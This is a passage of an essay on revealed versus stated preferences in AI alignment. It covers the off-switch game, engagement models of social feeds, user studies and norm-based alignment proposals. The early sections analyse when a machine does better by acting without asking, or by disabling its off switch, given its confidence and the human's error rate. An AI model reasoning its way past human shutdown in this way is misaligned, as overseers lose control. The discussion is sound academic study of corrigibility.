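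If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the change is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. It beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, and the machine does better by changing the flight without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a decision to a lightning strike that happens to turn the machine off, since neither gives any information about whether the action is good.

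The more confident the machine is, the less human error it takes to make acting better than waiting. If the probability that the change is good rises to 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. If the stakes are equal, the machine waits only while she is less likely to be wrong than it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses that a machine has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain what that person wants and knows that they are irrational.

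A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also warn designers against making a machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would be of little use. In their off-switch game, the machine can learn only from the person's decision. A machine that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the analysis to cases where the participants don't see everything that matters, and adds shutdown avoidance to the known dangers of such cases.

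### Where the error rate comes from

If choice is preference, the woman can't make the wrong decision about her flight. Whatever she does with the switch is what she prefers, so e is 0 by definition and the machine should always wait. The same would hold for the toddler.

Behaviourists can allow for slips, and for errors such as misreading a date, if they count hypothetical choices as well as actual ones and describe options as the chooser understands them. But they can't say that someone is mistaken about what she prefers if she knows the facts and would choose the same way every time.

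On the evidential reading, e can be above 0, and the machine needs an estimate of it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means the machine can't get one from her choices alone, so the designer has to make an assumption. If the designer puts e at 0.3, the assistant asks her about the flight; at 0.5, it doesn't ask. In the second case, she never gets to make the decision that might have shown the estimate was too high.

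### The dispute over paternalism

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) raises the main worry about treating choices only as evidence, which is how anyone can stop relying on people's choices without imposing "better values" on them from above. Choices reflect circumstances that only the chooser knows about, and they show what she does when she has to give something up. People can also make choices even when they find it hard to describe their values.

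Edelman argues that people may know best how to live, even though their choices aren't conclusive evidence of it. Someone may buy a car because they have no other way to get to work, or join a social network because employers advertise there. These choices are sensible, but they don't show that the person likes driving or social networks.

The behavioural reading has the opposite difficulty. Suppose a man opens a video app every evening, meaning to watch for five minutes, and watches until two in the morning. He chooses each video and knows what the app is like. On the behavioural reading this is what he prefers, so a system that serves his preferences should help him do it. A behaviourist can still say that the habit is bad for him, as she can about smoking. But then she needs a theory of what is good for people, and imposing that theory on him is more openly paternalistic than helping him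 stop after five minutes, as he wanted.

Someone who treats choices as evidence of preference can say that a person who chose to stay up wanted to sleep. But a developer can claim that any unwelcome choice went against what the person wanted. Many economists would limit such corrections to what a perfectly rational version of the person would choose. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, objects that satisfying this version's preferences might leave the actual person indifferent, or even deeply upset. A perfectly rational person may also prefer to suffer harm in someone else's place, so satisfying her preference needn't make her better off.

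Fanciullo thinks the debate conflates two senses of "preference". For example, Jill would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she has promised her husband to stay sober. She has a behavioural preference for water, which corresponds to Hausman's total ranking, and a genuine preference for wine, which reflects only what really attracts or repels her. The same distinction explains how someone can choose to go to the dentist while hating the idea.

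Fanciullo writes about how economists should think about welfare, and the distinction is hard to turn into instructions for an assistant. An assistant that served only genuine preferences might pour Jill the wine and cancel the dental appointment. The man with the video app may also be genuinely attracted to the next video. Even a developer who knew exactly which wants lay behind a choice would still have to decide which to serve.

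### Chips, salad and session length

Social media companies face this decision on a large scale, because they mostly learn what people want from their clicks and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but assumes that they want whatever they use. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may eat the second bowl too while wishing the host had taken it away, though she might have been glad of a refill if the bowl had held salad.

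In their model, each user has two parts. System 2 plans ahead and decides whether to open the app. System 1 reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. The result depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by doing something else in the same time.
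- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item keeps her going automatically.

The average number of items she views and her average net benefit are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted to see. The second covers those she views after losing interest, each of which reduces her benefit by W. If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows four feeds with v = 3 and W = 1.

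| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes double the length of her visit, but one doubles her benefit and the other halves it. A platform that measured only session length would count both as equal successes. If it kept making the original feed harder to stop, her sessions would grow to 12 items as her benefit fell to zero, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the difficulty of stopping changes, engagement peaks exactly where the benefit reaches zero. They suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

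In this model, content that is hard to stop consuming may also be more enjoyable, in which case making it somewhat more tempting can help the user. But the platform doesn't know whether the content is more enjoyable or just harder to stop.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, but nothing in the session data supports this. Infante and colleagues doubted that the reflective part of the mind has a full set of preferences. A behaviourist could avoid the stipulation by looking at more choices, such as whether the user installs an app blocker or which feed she would pick in the morning for that evening. If she would pick the second feed over the third, that is a preference in the behaviourist's sense. But watching the eighth video is also a choice, and the behaviourist needs a reason for putting the morning's choice ahead of it.

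### Asking users what they want

Several studies have compared what engagement-based ranking shows people with what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. But the audit found that the algorithm did not serve users' stated preferences, particularly about political posts, and showed them more emotional, partisan and hostile material than a ranking by those preferences would have. However, ranking by stated preferences might also have shown users more posts that reinforced their existing beliefs.

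An audit can't show whether people are better off with the alternative. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. Recommendations based on people's ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks than those based on their actual preferences, but people felt better off and thought their time was better spent. Someone who trusts only choices could reply that these benefits are self-reported, and that people clicked more on the recommendations based on their actual preferences.

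How a developer asks people what they want also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them, 29 per cent preferred a baseline feed, and the rest were neutral. With a structured manual method, 33 per cent preferred the resulting feed and 28 per cent the baseline, which was not a reliable difference. Interviews may uncover more of what people already want, or they may help people form a view.

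*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) is a much smaller and more detailed study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers excluded four people who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is.

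Kim and colleagues had participants choose a feed for an imaginary person, to discourage answers meant to make a good impression. The participants picked more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement, though people often like what they have made themselves. When choosing posts, they weighed accuracy and diversity against what that person would find entertaining and relevant.

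Stated wishes and engagement don't always conflict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that using answers to satisfaction questionnaires in training raised both satisfaction and watch time in a seven-day test on a short-video platform. The paper goes too far in treating the extra watch time as a sign of lasting value to users. The higher satisfaction is better evidence, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model watch time rises whether the feed is getting better or just harder to stop watching, and a week may be too short for anyone to quit.

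Developers can also choose a goal that comes from neither users' choices nor their wants. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes an experiment during the 2024 US election in which 9,386 desktop users saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months. Polarization fell and engagement did not. Many people would welcome that, but the researchers chose the goal for its value to society, not because each user had asked for it.

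### Norms that suit the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should follow norms that suit its role, as a good human assistant would. It shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, whether it infers them from people's choices or from what they say.

One of their reasons is that preferences change. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, a system can try to serve the better-informed ones. But people also practise an art to appreciate it more, or get used to bad conditions and stop wanting anything better. In such cases neither the earlier nor the later preferences need be better informed, so the system needs some other reason to choose between them. A system that serves whatever someone currently prefers may also have an incentive to change her preferences. Russell shares this concern,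 and thinks algorithms that select content to get clicks learn to make people's clicking more predictable. On the behavioural reading, such an algorithm would serve its users' new preferences very well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would stay aware of how little it knows about a person's wants, and would not assume that what she wanted in one situation carries over to another. When she has to choose between options that seem impossible to compare, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which is better. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help her harm somebody else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving mathematics homework, where people can usually say how much one consideration matters relative to another.

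They also think that RLHF already works this way in practice, although developers describe it differently. An annotator usually judges whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether she would like to read it. This explains the choice of the confident but wrong answer more simply. If the instructions asked for truthful answers, the annotator who picked it misapplied the standard. A developer can correct the label by checking the facts, without claiming to know what she wanted.

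A norm could also settle whether a machine should let a person switch it off, which the off-switch calculation makes depend on an estimate of how often that person makes mistakes. Most people would expect a human assistant to stop when her employer tells her to, even if she thinks he is making a mistake. A developer could require the same of a machine regardless of that estimate, and set a different rule for cars that carry toddlers.

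But role-based norms can be paternalistic too. A company could decide that a good assistant keeps adults away from cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the people affected to negotiate the norms, and they don't think a majority should always win. If most users say they would enjoy a system that can generate copyrighted stories, that is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but copyright holders may have a reasonable claim to a veto. Negotiation makes it harder for a developer to impose values alone, though somebody still has to decide who counts as affected and whose objections are reasonable.

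### Richer accounts of value

To follow a norm such as "respect the user's values", a system must be able to distinguish the user's values from everything else that affects their choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preference data can't make this distinction. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships produces the same data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction, or ask what she would choose with full information. But they then have to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and they can't get that from the preferences.

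AI companies also give their models written principles. Edelman and colleagues object that plain text doesn't distinguish a considered value from a slogan, or give a system a reliable way to reason from one case to the next. They propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why a person cares about something and how their values support one another, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. An assistant using such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy rather than the longest possible life.

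Edelman's earlier paper gives a more specific version, in which values are certain habits of attention. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and would happily let a machine do it if the machine did it equally well. Someone who tries to be honest with her friends because she thinks honesty is part of friendship wouldn't want a clone to do it for her, even if she got the same benefits. Edelman counts only the second sort of habit as a value.

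Edelman gives the example of Janet, who takes a miserable job to feed her children. If she looked for many different ways to take responsibility for her family, the choice expresses one of her values. If she was desperate for any job that paid, it mostly reflects her situation. Edelman proposes that welfare calculations and recommender systems count only choices that express values, so that companies don't get credit for choices people made because they had little alternative. But Janet needs the job in either case, so an assistant that ignored her choice would let her down. Edelman also suggests asking such people whether they wish their situation had been different, which seems safer.

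Edelman acknowledges that providing this information takes more introspection and eloquence than making a choice, and that it is much harder to verify. A system that relied on it might serve articulate people best. The 2025 paper describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Researchers have not widely adopted such ideas. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, three of them about learning from human preferences or feedback, so the sample probably overstates the emphasis on preferences. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses the most recent proposals.

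### Learning the norms from people

The main objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that developers have to learn norms from human judgements, so they face the same difficulties as with preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept that norms have to be learned this way. They say that annotators' preferences still serve as data from which a system learns an approximation of the norms, and that any formal theory of moral reasoning must itself be checked against human judgement.

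Judgements about norms can be as unstable as other answers. When annotators gave conflicting harm ratings to the reactor prompts, for example, they were trying to apply a norm, not reporting a taste. Most annotators may also fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system trained on their majority view will then almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect. That may well be right, but a developer has to adopt this rule before looking at the ratings, because the ratings alone don't show whose judgement is better.

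Changing the target makes some disagreements easier to resolve. If two annotators disagree about whether an answer is true, they can look up the facts, and if they disagree about whether it is harmful, they can give reasons and perhaps change their minds. This works less well for the goldfish poems. An assistant meant to find poems a reader will enjoy still needs her choices to learn which of the two she likes.
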